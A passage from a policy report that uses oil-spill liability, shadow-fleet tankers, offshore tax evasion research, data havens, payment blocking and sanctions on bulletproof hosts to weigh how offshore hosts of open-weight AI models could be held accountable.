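| Registered owner | Tevere Shipping | Mare Shipping |
| Paid by the insurer | 12.8 million euros | 22.8 million euros |
| Paid by the Fund | 116.9 million euros (by 2011) | 147.9 million euros |
| Criminal courts' award | 203.8 million euros | 1,439 million euros |
| Charterer and classification society | Paid about 207 million euros in damages | Classification society won in New York; claim in France open in 2025 |
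| Time to the last major ruling | 13 years | 24 years |

The awards overlap with claims on the Fund, so the rows can't be added to get a total. Payments under the conventions were similar after both spills. Most of the difference came from what victims received beyond those payments, which depended on whether their own courts could reach a rich company. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they fit the prediction that victims often can't collect from the responsible party even when they can identify it.

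### Tankers that leave the insured system

The conventions depend on owners having real insurance and on ports checking it. A growing number of tankers operate outside this system, carrying oil from Russia, Iran and Venezuela in breach of Western sanctions. Those sanctions also keep mainstream insurers out of much of this trade. This shadow fleet grew to more than 2,100 vessels in early 2026, according to data from the ship-tracking company Windward cited in Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration*.

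Some of these ships have no valid registration. In the first quarter of 2026, 290 tankers were broadcasting fraudulent flags, and 88% had links to Western sanctions. The IMO counted 529 falsely flagged ships of all kinds over a year. The Maritime Executive (2026) reports that nearly 40 countries had found their flags in use without their consent. Of the 529 ships, 356 also had no classification society (Company of Master Mariners of Australia's *IMO counts 529 vessels flying false flags*), so no recognised organisation was vouching for the hulls of about two thirds of them.

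The Fund would still have to pay if one of these ships caused a spill in a member country. Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*, a report on the Funds' meetings in November 2025, describes the Director's concern that the Fund might also have to cover the first layer if the owner or insurer failed to put up its share or couldn't open a bank account to pay from. In a spill like that of the Prestige, the Fund would have had to pay another 22.8 million euros, about 13% of the combined limit. Victims would get the same amount, but law-abiding oil importers would pay the uninsured owner's share. In a country outside the Fund, the victims would bear the loss themselves.

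The shadow fleet is also evidence of displacement. More than 300 of its tankers moved to fraudulent flags in 2025, often after changing flags several times, according to Sea and Job's *A Structural Shift in Russia's Shadow Fleet*. Permissive registers such as Gabon's and the Cook Islands' struck them off. A ship under a false flag has no state to protect it, so foreign navies may board it. Western governments began boarding and detaining such ships in December 2025. Nearly 70 tankers have switched to the Russian flag since May 2025, 40 of them after the boardings began.

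The ships changed flags soon after registers and navies became stricter, and that timing is better evidence than anything yet available for AI hosts. But the ships were escaping sanctions that would have ended their business, whereas a safety rule would have made it somewhat more expensive. An owner who could comply by buying insurance might well have stayed. The move to the Russian register was also unexpected. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?* argues that Russia had benefited from keeping its distance from these tankers and fell back on its own register when other flags became harder to get. Enforcement did not stop the ships from sailing, but it gave them a flag state that other governments can hold responsible.

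### What carries over to model hosting

The company in B closely resembles a one-ship company. It has few assets, and its owners can set up another company if it fails.

Compulsory insurance with a direct claim, backed by a fund, could therefore work for hosts in much the same way. If the 10 million euros of losses in the example were split in the same proportions as the Prestige payments, the host's insurer would pay about 1.3 million and the fund 8.7 million. Victims in E would not need to enforce a judgment in B. The fund would need contributors that are easy to find and whose bills are easy to measure, such as large cloud companies or big buyers of hosted models. The fund would do little to make the host careful, since others would pay most of the cost.

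Several features of shipping make the system easier to run there:

- **Identity.** A ship is one object, and it keeps the same IMO number for life, however often it changes its name or flag. A model's weights are more like the drawings for a ship, but a new host can put them to use within hours, while a new tanker takes years and tens of millions of dollars. A country that detains a ship removes the danger, but one that shuts down a host stops only that host.
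- **Causation.** A wreck and an oil slick usually show which ship did the damage, but a break-in rarely leads back to a model or its host. The Fund does cover spills from unidentified tankers, but claimants must still prove that the oil came from a tanker. An AI fund with the same rule would leave out victims who couldn't show that an open-weight model was involved.
- **Arrival.** A tanker has to enter a port to deliver its cargo, which gives inspectors a chance to check its insurance certificate. A host can serve customers in E without any of its property ever entering the country.
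- **Size of the loss.** A tanker can't spill more oil than it carries, and insurers have decades of claims to learn from. The number of machines a host rents says little about how much harm one customer could do with them, so a cap based on size would be hard to set.

The parties also correspond only loosely. Total chose the Erika but did not build or own it, so its closest equivalent is a large deployer or router that chooses a host. The developer is more like a shipyard, which designs the vessel and then loses control of it. The oil conventions place no liability on shipyards. But a shipyard sells each ship to one buyer, while an open-weight developer lets anyone copy its model.

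## Experiments and before-and-after studies in offshore finance

Research on offshore finance gives better evidence than the Erika and Prestige cases, which don't show how companies usually behave or what would have happened under different rules. In one experiment, researchers emailed thousands of firms around the world and recorded which were willing to break identity rules. Other researchers compared bank deposits before and after governments acted against bank secrecy, to test whether activity moves to lenient places.

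### An experiment with invented customers

A shell company has no real business, but it can own property and hold a bank account. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, requires that authorities be able to trace every such company to its real owner. Authorities depend on the firms that set up companies for a fee to do this, because those firms deal with the customer.

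In 2010 and 2011 Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies check who their customers are. They posed as 21 invented consultants from different countries and wrote to 3,773 firms in more than 170 countries and territories. Each consultant said he wanted a company to limit his legal liability, pay less tax and keep his affairs confidential, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents he had to send. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the results with those of a second round ten years later.

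| Firm's response | 2010–11 (7,146 approaches) | 2020–21 (about 5,400 approaches) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the business | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Required certified identity documents | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Required uncertified identity documents | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Required no identity documents | 8.7% | 10% |

In the first round, 22% of the replies offered a company without requiring any identification. A customer had to approach about 11 firms on average to get such an offer.

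Firms in tax havens, which offer foreigners low taxes and secrecy, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries. To get an untraceable company, a customer had to approach more than 25 firms in havens, about 12 in developing countries, and about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. American firms seldom replied, but they required no identification in 274 of their 660 replies.

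The researchers also varied the emails at random to measure how firms reacted to different kinds of customer. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014) reports that hints of terrorism, or a mention of the American tax authority, led to fewer offers of anonymous companies but also fewer requests for proper identification. Both can fall because firms can also refuse or not reply. Firms complied less often when customers offered to pay extra. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, found that firms in havens responded to a mention of international law. Overall, though, firms paid little attention to how risky a customer looked.

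The comparison between countries is weaker evidence than the comparison between emails, because nobody can assign firms to countries at random. The researchers also found the firms through web searches, counted a missing reply as compliance, and recorded offers rather than sales. The good result for havens is still plausible, because rich countries had spent years pressing them to tighten their laws. Findley and colleagues found that firms behaved better in countries with stricter laws on paper, but the laws accounted for only 17% of the differences between countries. American firms did much worse than American law would suggest.

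The second round's figures were slightly worse than the first's, despite a decade of reform, but the list of firms had changed, so the difference may mean little. One of the main reforms in those years was the public register of company owners. Several governments introduced these registers without checking the entries, and the British one lists a "Mr Jesus Christ" who lives in "Heaven".

The people behind the company in B could therefore probably hide their names by sending about ten emails and buying a shell company. A law that made hosts publish their company names would not reveal the owners.

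A regulator could use the same method to test how AI hosts behave in practice. It could open accounts under invented identities, randomly assign each host a harmless or a suspicious customer, and record which hosts asked questions or closed the account.

### A European tax that depositors could avoid

In the early 2000s, a French household could keep money in a Swiss bank and not declare the interest at home. Switzerland didn't treat this as a crime, so it gave France no information. The EU Savings Directive, which took effect on July 1, 2005, was meant to tax such households without ending bank secrecy. It covered the EU and 15 offshore centres. Swiss banks withheld 15% of the interest they paid to EU households, and three quarters of the revenue went to the households' home countries. Customers could avoid the tax by letting the bank report their income, so it affected only those who wanted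 to keep that income secret.

*Tax evasion and Swiss bank deposits* (Johannesen, 2014) measured the response with data from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. The data show, for example, how much German residents hold in Swiss banks each quarter. Residents of countries outside the EU didn't have to pay the tax, so they served as the comparison group. If EU residents' deposits fell from 100 to 70 while other foreigners' deposits rose from 100 to 105, the estimated effect would be a fall of one third, because the method assumes that EU deposits would otherwise also have risen to 105.

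Johannesen found a fall in deposits of 30% to 40%, all within two quarters around the start of the tax. The tax was modest, at 4,500 euros a year on a deposit of 1 million euros earning 3% interest. Many depositors evidently found it cheaper to move or disguise their money than to pay.

There was no sign that much of the money went home. EU residents' deposits in Macao and Panama, which had not joined the directive, roughly quadrupled in the statistical model that Johannesen considered more reliable for those two places, but did not clearly increase in another model. Deposits there had started so small that an increase of this size can't account for most of the missing money. Johannesen had no comparable data for larger centres outside the directive, such as Singapore and Hong Kong.

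Some of the money stayed in Switzerland. Swiss deposits in the name of Panamanian companies rose by 64% to 129%, depending on the comparison. The University of Copenhagen's *Economist spots tax haven loophole in EU legislation* explains that the directive covered only accounts that people held in their own names, so a household could escape the tax by making a shell company the formal owner.

Johannesen tested indirectly whether depositors had brought their money home. Doing so costs less if the home country has low taxes, so Swiss deposits should have fallen most among residents of low-tax countries, but they did not. EU households voluntarily reported only about 6% of their Swiss interest income in 2005 and 11% in 2007, and some of the households that reported had probably declared their income all along.

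### Treaties between pairs of countries

In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, told tax havens to each sign at least 12 treaties on sharing bank information or face sanctions. Every haven agreed within five days, and they signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year. Almost a third of the 2009 treaties were between two havens, so they did not help the countries losing tax revenue.

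The treaties required countries to share information only on request. France had to name a taxpayer and show good reason for suspicion before Switzerland would answer. In *The End of Bank Secrecy*, Johannesen and Zucman (2014) point out that the United States made only 894 requests under all its treaties between 2006 and 2010, although a single Swiss bank had admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

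Johannesen and Zucman used BIS data on 13 havens from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. They compared pairs of countries that had signed a treaty, such as France and Switzerland, with pairs that had not. A treaty reduced the deposits it covered by about 11%. If tax evaders owned half of these deposits and nobody else reacted, the evaders moved about 22% of theirs. Deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, did not change, so it is less likely that the financial crisis or some other trend caused the fall.

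Most of the money seems to have moved to other havens. In the version of the model that allows for such moves, a treaty reduced the deposits it covered by about 14%. If the haven that signed had held a tenth of a country's offshore deposits, that country's deposits in each other haven rose by about 1.2% on average. For a country with $10 billion in havens, including $1 billion in the one that signed, about $137 million would leave that haven and $108 million would appear in others. The estimates are too imprecise to give an exact share, but they are consistent with the totals. Total deposits in havens stayed at about $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which had signed two treaties that met the OECD's standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which had signed 19.

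One case shows how evaders reasoned. After France and Switzerland agreed to share information, the wealth manager of one of France's richest people was recorded discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts worth 160 million dollars. He suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had such an agreement with France. The money went back to France only after the recording became public.

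The target of 12 treaties per haven left many such gaps. With 52 havens and about 220 possible partners, full coverage would have required about 11,000 treaties. If every haven had signed exactly 12, the network would have been about 6% complete. Johannesen and Zucman therefore favoured a "big bang", a single agreement that would bring in all the havens at once.

### American law and access to the dollar

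The United States put pressure on the banks themselves. In 2008 an American court demanded the names of clients of the Swiss bank UBS who had undeclared accounts. UBS handed over information on thousands of clients and agreed to pay $780 million. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in 2010, required financial institutions worldwide to report their American customers. An institution that refuses loses 30% of certain payments it receives from the United States. Few international banks can do without American investments and dollar payments, so refusing would cost most of them far more than losing some American clients. By 2022 the United States had FATCA agreements with 113 countries (Parrinello 2026, *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency*).

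The best figure on tax compliance comes from the wider American campaign that began in 2008. *Exchange of Information and Bank Deposits in International Financial Centres* (O'Reilly, Parra Ramirez and Stemmer, 2019) cites a study of American tax records that found about 60,000 people had disclosed offshore accounts worth around 120 billion dollars, an average of 2 million each. These disclosures are better evidence of compliance than a fall in deposits, which shows only that money left a bank. The extra tax came to between 0.7 and 1 billion dollars.

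Studies of FATCA itself have to rely on less direct evidence. Some Americans had sent money to a company in a haven and invested it back in the United States as if they were foreigners. *Cross-Border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2018) summarises work by De Simone, Lester and Markle, who found that investment in American shares from havens fell significantly after FATCA. But investment in property and art, which banks didn't have to report, increased, and more Americans gave up their citizenship. Pressure through the banks worked on the money they held, but some owners moved their wealth into other forms.

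### Automatic exchange among more than a hundred countries

FATCA encouraged other governments to ask for similar information. In July 2014 the OECD published the Common Reporting Standard. Under it, banks and other financial institutions in participating countries find out where their foreign customers live and report their balances, interest and dividends to the local tax authority every year. The authority passes the data to each customer's home country, which doesn't need to suspect anyone first. Exchanges began in 2017, and 125 tax administrations took part in 2025.

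Casi and colleagues also used BIS data, from late 2014 to September 2017, to compare deposits in havens with deposits in other countries before and after each haven passed its law. Haven deposits fell by 11.9%, or 46 billion dollars. The fall was 11.5% in the published version (Casi and colleagues, 2020). Without the havens inside the EU, where the Savings Directive had already had an effect, the fall was 27.9%.

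The United States has never joined the standard. Casi and colleagues found that after the standard took effect, deposits there rose by 10.9%, or 60 billion dollars, compared with other countries that aren't havens. That is more than the measured fall in the havens, so some of the money must have come from elsewhere. The BIS figures don't show whether a particular deposit moved from Jersey to New York, and the researchers had no good data on how much money returned to depositors' home countries. But the timing suggests that the United States, as the largest financial centre outside the agreement, attracted people who wanted secrecy. *A Call to Action* (Spengel, Casi and colleagues, 2019) compared 41 national laws and recommended international pressure on the United States to join.

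In an OECD study using data to early 2019, O'Reilly and colleagues found a larger effect. When automatic exchange began between a haven and another country, the deposits it covered fell by 22%, or by 17% after allowing for FATCA. They also reported that total deposits in havens had fallen by 410 billion dollars, or 24%, since 2008. More than half of that fall came by mid-2011, in the years after the financial crisis and long before automatic exchange, so the total is weak evidence of the standard's effect.

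### Whether falling deposits mean less evasion

McCauley (2019), in workshop comments with the same title as the OECD paper, questioned whether a fall in deposits proves that evasion has fallen. Deposits may fall because the money has moved to "another flag of convenience", where its owner still evades tax. Evasion can also fall without any change in deposits, if the owner leaves the money in Jersey and starts paying tax.

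People also hold money abroad for reasons other than tax. McCauley noted that a change in American deposit-insurance fees, costing banks about 0.1% of the sums involved, had moved half a trillion dollars out of offshore deposits. He also found that the OECD paper's data wrongly counted two countries as exchanging information with each other if both had begun exchanging with anyone. This error may have made the estimated effect too small.

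Tax records can help address McCauley's main objection because they show whether people declare their wealth. In *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2024) used Danish tax records to study whether taxpayers brought money home, declared it themselves or got caught in audits that used the new bank reports. All three increased, and the largest response was bringing money home. They estimated that automatic exchange had closed about 70% of the offshore tax gap, the tax that Denmark should have collected on foreign wealth but didn't. Boas and colleagues (2026) called the change an "informational big-bang" in September 2026, when the team was still working on the paper.

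Denmark has a capable tax authority, and the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange* warns that other countries, especially developing ones, may benefit less. The EU Tax Observatory's Global Tax Evasion Report 2024 used the Danish case to draw up three global scenarios, which are reliable only if other countries resemble Denmark. The world's offshore wealth has not shrunk since the standard began, but according to Parrinello, much less of it is now hidden from tax authorities.

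Havens still report about 40% less wealth than researchers estimate they hold. Parrinello describes several ways in which owners avoid the reports:

- **Other assets.** About 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, or 45 billion dollars, went into British property, which the standard doesn't cover.
- **Companies as owners.** Tax authorities could match 82% to 96% of accounts in individuals' own names to a taxpayer. For companies that only hold investments, the figure was about 60% in Denmark and Great Britain.
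- **Weaker reporters.** Leaked data from an Isle of Man bank showed that the bank itself did not have to report 81% of the wealth that residents of participating countries kept there. The duty had passed to small investment and trust firms, some of which the customers themselves controlled.
- **Bought citizenship.** Some countries sell passports, which a customer can use to make a bank send its report to the wrong government. Haven deposits in the name of such countries' residents rose by about 50% after they introduced these schemes.

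Enforcement made a large difference even among countries with the same rules. Parrinello cites research in which strong enforcement by havens increased the return of money by up to 73%, while weak enforcement had no effect.

### Why coverage and pressure both matter

Earlier treaties that covered only some countries led people to move money to places outside them, while the near-universal Common Reporting Standard probably reduced evasion. The standard covered more countries, and it also required them to share information automatically rather than on request. Either difference could explain why it worked better.

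The earlier reforms help to separate these explanations. The Savings Directive was also automatic, but money moved to the many havens and the accounts in company names that it left out, so an automatic rule wasn't enough on its own. The treaties for exchanging information on request eventually covered many more countries, but O'Reilly and colleagues found that later ones had less effect than the first. Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz (2023) report that Menkhoff and Miethe also saw the effect fade, so wide coverage wasn't enough either. This comparison covers a handful of reforms from different years, so it is much less secure than the estimate for any one of them.

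Under pressure from large markets, reluctant countries took part, but gaps remained where the demands were narrow. The G20 demanded only 12 treaties from each haven, and signing slowed considerably after 2010, when the network was still far from complete. FATCA produced reports only on Americans because the United States asked for nothing else. The United States could stay outside the wider standard because no other country had similar power over American banks.

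### Who would report on AI hosts

A bank is useful to a tax authority because it knows its customers, holds their money, and has a valuable business to protect. A large AI host is in a similar position, but the company in B is more like the small firms in the Isle of Man. It would have to report on its own customers, and it has little to lose if it reports badly.

Parrinello recommends moving the reporting duty from such firms to the banks behind them. For open-weight models, the duty would move from the host to the data-centre owner in C or to a large cloud company. The owner could report which tenants rent many AI chips, who controls those tenants and whether they sell access to a model, but not what the host's customers are doing. A router's operator could report some of that, but only for traffic that passes through the router.

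The reports would also be harder to use. A tax authority can compare a bank's report with a tax return and investigate any difference. There is no such return for AI misuse, and a list of a host's customers doesn't show which of them is planning a break-in. The list would help mainly after an attack, if the police already had some evidence pointing to that host. Tax data also have an obvious recipient, the country where the customer lives. A criminal in one country can use a host in B to attack people in E, so the agreement would have to specify which governments may see the report.

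### What could take the place of the dollar

FATCA works because a bank that refuses to report loses something worth more than its secret customers. The data-centre owner in C could similarly lose its supply of advanced chips or its access to American and European customers. Know-your-customer rules for computing would use this kind of leverage, and governments could also put pressure on payment companies. Even if the company in B doesn't care about these threats, the owner in C probably does, and it can end the host's contract.

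A threat to stop selling chips would take effect more slowly than a threat to cut off dollar payments, because a bank needs those payments every day, while a data centre can run for years on chips it already owns. The threat would also matter less for small models, which people can run on ordinary computers.

Customers could probably change hosts even more easily than depositors changed havens. A depositor has to trust the new bank with a fortune, while a customer risks little more than the price of a subscription and can get the same model elsewhere.

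The United States matters even more here than in banking, because companies labelled American handle most of the independent hosts' traffic on OpenRouter. An agreement without the United States would leave out most of this traffic, and customers could avoid its rules by using American hosts. An American rule alone would cover most of the traffic, but the few customers who wanted a careless host could still find one abroad.

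McCauley's objection would apply to any study of such a rule. If hosts in E reported fewer suspicious requests after the rule took effect, criminals might have given up or moved to B. To find out which, investigators would have to record the models and hosts criminals had used, for instance from seized computers, and compare attacks before and after the rule.

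## Case histories of data havens and other offshore online services

FATCA worked because banks could not do without the dollar. Online services based abroad also depend on other companies, and a few well-documented cases show which of those companies matter most. Case histories can show step by step why a service lasted or failed, but not how often either happens. The known cases are a selected sample, because journalists write about bold services and prosecutors go after large ones. If 95 of 100 evasive hosts never attracted attention, we would know little about them even if the other five had all closed.

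### HavenCo, a data centre on a sea fort

In 2000 a group of American entrepreneurs set up a data centre on Sealand, a wartime anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the British coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate-radio broadcaster, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it an independent principality. The entrepreneurs wanted their company, HavenCo, to run a data haven, a place that stores data other countries prohibit. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) reconstructs HavenCo's history from company documents, British government files and the founders' own accounts.

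HavenCo promised to keep its customers' data beyond the reach of foreign courts. It expected most of its business to come from companies that wanted to protect their records from subpoenas, and one plan predicted revenue of up to $65 million by the end of the third year. It still banned some uses, including spam, drug-money laundering and child sexual abuse material.

HavenCo ended up with about ten customers, mostly gambling sites. Its cable connection to England was late, and the company providing the service then went bankrupt, which caused a two-month outage. The satellite link it used instead was about as fast as a good home connection of the time. Hosting on Sealand also cost roughly ten times as much as hosting on land.

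Few customers gained anything from storing data with HavenCo. If a company does business in the United States, an American court can order it to hand over any data it controls, wherever the servers are. Gambling sites had to set up companies in the countries where they wanted to take payments, and usually rented servers there too. Professional criminals could get an ordinary server with a stolen credit card. The Tibetan government in exile, HavenCo's one publicly confirmed client, later used a host in Arkansas.

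HavenCo also depended on the Bates family, who ruled Sealand. In 2002 a Malaysian entrepreneur proposed streaming films from the platform. The family refused because they feared that the United States would press Britain to act against Sealand. That November they took over the company under an agreement with Ryan Lackey, the founder who had been running it. Lackey said the family broke the agreement within days and owed him 220,000 dollars, which Roy Bates's son Michael disputes. HavenCo's website went offline in 2008.

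No government ordered HavenCo to close. The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu attributed its failure to governments' power over banks and other intermediaries. Grimmelmann considers this incomplete and argues that HavenCo failed for lack of law, because nothing protected it from Sealand's own rulers.

The company in B would avoid HavenCo's worst practical problems by renting machines in an ordinary data centre. It might also find more customers among people reputable hosts turn away. But it would still need a way to take payments and a government that tolerated it.

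### Online gambling from Antigua

Unlike Sealand, the Caribbean state of Antigua and Barbuda had a recognised government and a successful online industry. In the 1990s it licensed companies that took bets from Americans by phone and over the internet. American prosecutors charged several of their operators. Jay Cohen, a founder of the Antiguan company World Sports Exchange, returned to New York to fight the charges and went to prison, while the company kept taking bets.

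The prosecutions led Antigua to complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Antigua argued that the United States had broken a commitment to free trade in recreational services (Wohl, 2009, *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute*). Antigua won, but the United States did not open its market.

In 2007 a WTO arbitrator allowed Antigua to suspend trade obligations to the United States worth up to $21 million a year. Antigua had claimed annual losses of $3.4 billion, according to the US Trade Representative, so the arbitrator granted about 0.6% of its claim. Antigua could do little to restrict American services without harming itself, so the WTO let it suspend American intellectual property rights instead. Antigua said it had lost thousands of jobs and never received a settlement proposal, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WTO Antigua To Retaliate Against US By Suspending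 IP Rights Protection* (2013).

*US Misrepresentations Called Out By Antigua In Online Gambling Case At WTO* (New, 2017) reported that by 2017 the United States owed Antigua about 200 million dollars and had offered about 2 million. The amount owed isn't strictly a debt, because the WTO does not impose fines and the award only permits retaliation. The US Trade Representative's case page, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, still lists the dispute as pending.

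Meanwhile the United States had begun to target payments. A 2006 law prohibited gambling companies from accepting money for illegal online bets and required banks and card networks to have procedures for blocking such payments. PartyGaming, a large company listed in London, stopped taking American bets almost immediately, but some competitors continued. In 2011 prosecutors charged the founders of three poker sites, alleging that they had disguised players' payments as purchases of goods such as jewellery and golf balls.

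Payment blocking therefore removed companies with shareholders and a reputation to protect more easily than those willing to hide what they were doing. If E kept out AI hosts from B, B might bring a trade complaint like Antigua's, but Antigua's experience suggests that a small country can win and still not regain its customers.

### Banks that served spam-advertised shops

The best measurements of pressure on payments come from online shops that used spam to advertise medicines and pirated software. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected almost a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010. They grouped the shops by sales organisation, bought goods from them, and identified the bank that received the money for 76 purchases.

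Only 13 banks received payments for the goods advertised in the spam, and three of them handled payments for more than 95% of those goods. Hosting was much easier to replace than a bank. Thousands of companies offered it, and a virtual server from a host that resisted complaints could cost as little as 30 dollars a month. A new domain name could cost less than a dollar. Opening an account for card payments at another bank took days or weeks, and few banks knowingly accepted such risky customers.

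In late 2011, companies whose products were being copied began to use this weakness. An investigator would place an order, and the card network would identify the shop's bank and tell it to act or face fines. A shop that lost its account could also lose the money the bank held to cover refunds. This was often 10% of several months' revenue, and in many cases more than a million dollars.

In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues tracked 40 sales organisations through 429 successful purchases over about two years. When a card account dropped out of use, they recorded what happened at the next purchase. The table compares accounts that had received complaints with those that had not.

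| | Medicines, no complaint | Medicines, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |
| Next payment went to the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Next payment went to another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

After a complaint, sellers of pirated software and medicines usually had to find another bank, but only the software sellers were more likely to stop taking payments altogether. One large software company had complained about every software seller and pursued each new account. Complaints about medicines were less thorough, and the medicine trade was larger and more profitable. The software result rests on only six of 16 accounts, and nobody chose at random which accounts received complaints. Sellers' messages support the result, though, including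 one on a Russian-language forum that said "All OEM affiliate programs have closed", referring to the pirated-software trade.

Two surviving software sellers kept their banks by dropping the products of the company that had complained, because only a brand's owner could file a complaint. Other sellers misreported what they sold. In 2010 almost 90% of the medicine payments carried the correct business code, but in the last two months of the study close to 70% carried a false one, such as the code for grocery shops. One software seller took payments through a Spanish car-rental agency.

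Some medicine sellers tried to keep investigators out by asking new customers for photo identification. This also drove away real customers, and one advertiser reported that only about 10% of orders went through. Sellers who switched to PayPal or Bitcoin had little success.

A later case also suggests that customers don't readily change how they pay to keep using a service. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) analysed the leaked customer database of vDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. After vDOS lost access to PayPal, customers who had paid through regulated methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. The data end in July 2016, and paying with cryptocurrency has become easier since then.

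The same pressure could work on an AI host that sells subscriptions to the public. But the card networks already had rules against selling counterfeit goods, and a test purchase was enough to prove a violation. A test purchase from the company in B could show that its model helps with a break-in, but the bank would have to act only if a law or card rule prohibited providing that help. Brand owners also had a reason to keep complaining, because they wanted to recover lost sales, whereas victims of a break-in rarely know whom to complain about. A host that sold mainly to criminals might already be taking cryptocurrency.

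### Hosting companies under sanctions

Bulletproof hosts rent servers to criminals and ignore abuse complaints. In 2025 the United States and its allies sanctioned several of these companies. Such sanctions freeze a company's assets and prohibit people in the sanctioning country from doing business with it.

Zservers, a Russian company that had served the ransomware group LockBit, came under sanctions in February. Dutch police also seized 127 of its servers in Amsterdam, so its customers lost those machines immediately. ITPro's *A major ransomware hosting provider just got hit US with sanctions* calls the Zservers operation a takedown, but quotes a security expert who considered the sanctions on Aeza, the next host targeted, only a temporary disruption.

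The United States sanctioned Aeza Group on July 1, 2025, along with two affiliated companies and four people. The security company Silent Push then detected Aeza's infrastructure moving to a different network. In November, according to the news site The Record, the American and British governments sanctioned Hypercore as a front for Aeza. The investigative outlet VSquare reported that Aeza could continue to operate in Europe because the EU had not sanctioned it.

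The security company Recorded Future (2025) found that Stark Industries had already moved some of its infrastructure when the EU sanctioned it on May 20, 2025. Nine days after the sanctions, Stark's business reappeared under a new name and transferred assets to a company registered in the Netherlands.

Media Land, a hosting company based in St Petersburg, is the best-documented case. On November 19, 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia announced sanctions against it. Britain's National Crime Agency expected the sanctions to make it harder for criminals to plan and carry out their schemes (*Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies*, 2025). Two months later, Team Cymru's *MediaLand Isn't Dormant* reported that the company's network was still hosting suspicious sites and scanning the internet for poorly protected devices.

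In July 2026, American prosecutors unsealed charges against Media Land, its sister company ML.Cloud and three people. The US Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes* lists 42 victims in 21 states, with losses of more than $62 million. The defendants are in Russia, and the charges remain unproven. Media Land also had infrastructure in China, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States, so several governments could act against parts of it without Russia's help.

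The service did run into serious trouble in late April 2026, when one of its main products stopped working for several days. Around that time a Russian court heard an appeal by the owner, Alexander Volosovik, against house arrest in a case about payment fraud. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) followed 2,240 of the service's customer domains, the web addresses that its customers used:

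- In June, 1,439 of the domains were still active, or 64%.
- Of those, 1,156 still used infrastructure known to belong to the service. That is about 80% of the active domains and 52% of the original total.
- Another 84 had moved to Cloudflare, a large American company that also serves millions of legitimate sites.

It is hard to judge how much of the decline the disruption caused, because criminals often abandon domains after a few weeks anyway, and Intel 471 has no comparison group of similar domains at an undisturbed host. Intel 471 and the other security companies that studied these hosts also sell information about such threats. But their measurements all suggest that naming a host did not stop its servers. New competitors appeared quickly, including a former reseller who advertised the same kind of service for $80 per domain.

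The sanctions didn't shut these hosts down, partly because the hosts had few ties to the countries that imposed the sanctions, and their customers had chosen them for resisting pressure. An AI host that served businesses would lose much more from sanctions, because its customers, bank and chip suppliers would have to stop dealing with it. A host with mostly criminal customers could probably change its name and continue if it could still rent machines, which would be hardest for a host of the largest models.

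### Enforcement against foreign AI services

Authorities have also taken action against AI services based abroad. In the cases below, they named the company that offered the service to the public or built the product.

| Case | Who was named | Response | Whether users lost access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's data-protection authority and DeepSeek, January 2025 | The two Chinese companies behind the chatbot | They said they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them | The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but the model remained available elsewhere |
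| European data-protection authorities and Clearview AI, 2022–2024 | The American company | It denied that European law applied to it | It said it had no customers in the EU |
| San Francisco and "nudify" websites, from August 2024 | The operators of 16 sites, some of them unidentified | One operator settled, and others went offline or blocked Californians | At least ten sites had become unavailable in California by mid-2025 |

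The Italian authority ordered DeepSeek's companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The app had already left Apple's and Google's Italian stores a day earlier, so the order may not be why new users could no longer download it. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the order, and the order did not stop other companies from hosting it. Someone in Italy could therefore keep using R1 through an American host without sending any data to DeepSeek.

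Clearview AI collected billions of photos from the internet so that police could search them for faces. Italy, Greece and France each fined it 20 million euros, and the Netherlands fined it 30.5 million. France later fined it another 5.2 million for not complying with its order. There is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of these fines. It had no office in the EU, so regulators had little to seize there. The Dutch authority said it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible, since they might travel to Europe.

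Nudify sites use AI to turn ordinary photos of people into fake nude images. San Francisco's city attorney had more success against them than the European authorities had against Clearview, at least in cutting off local users. But a site that blocks Californians can still serve everyone else, and new sites are cheap to set up. The lawsuit sought penalties and an end to the service rather than compensation for the women and girls in the pictures. One operator, Briver, settled and agreed to pay 100,000 dollars.

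These sites are probably the closest existing match for the company in B, because altered open-weight image models are commonly used to make such pictures. But the city sued over the images the sites offered to make, not over hosting a particular model. As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no public case against a company simply for hosting another developer's open weights.

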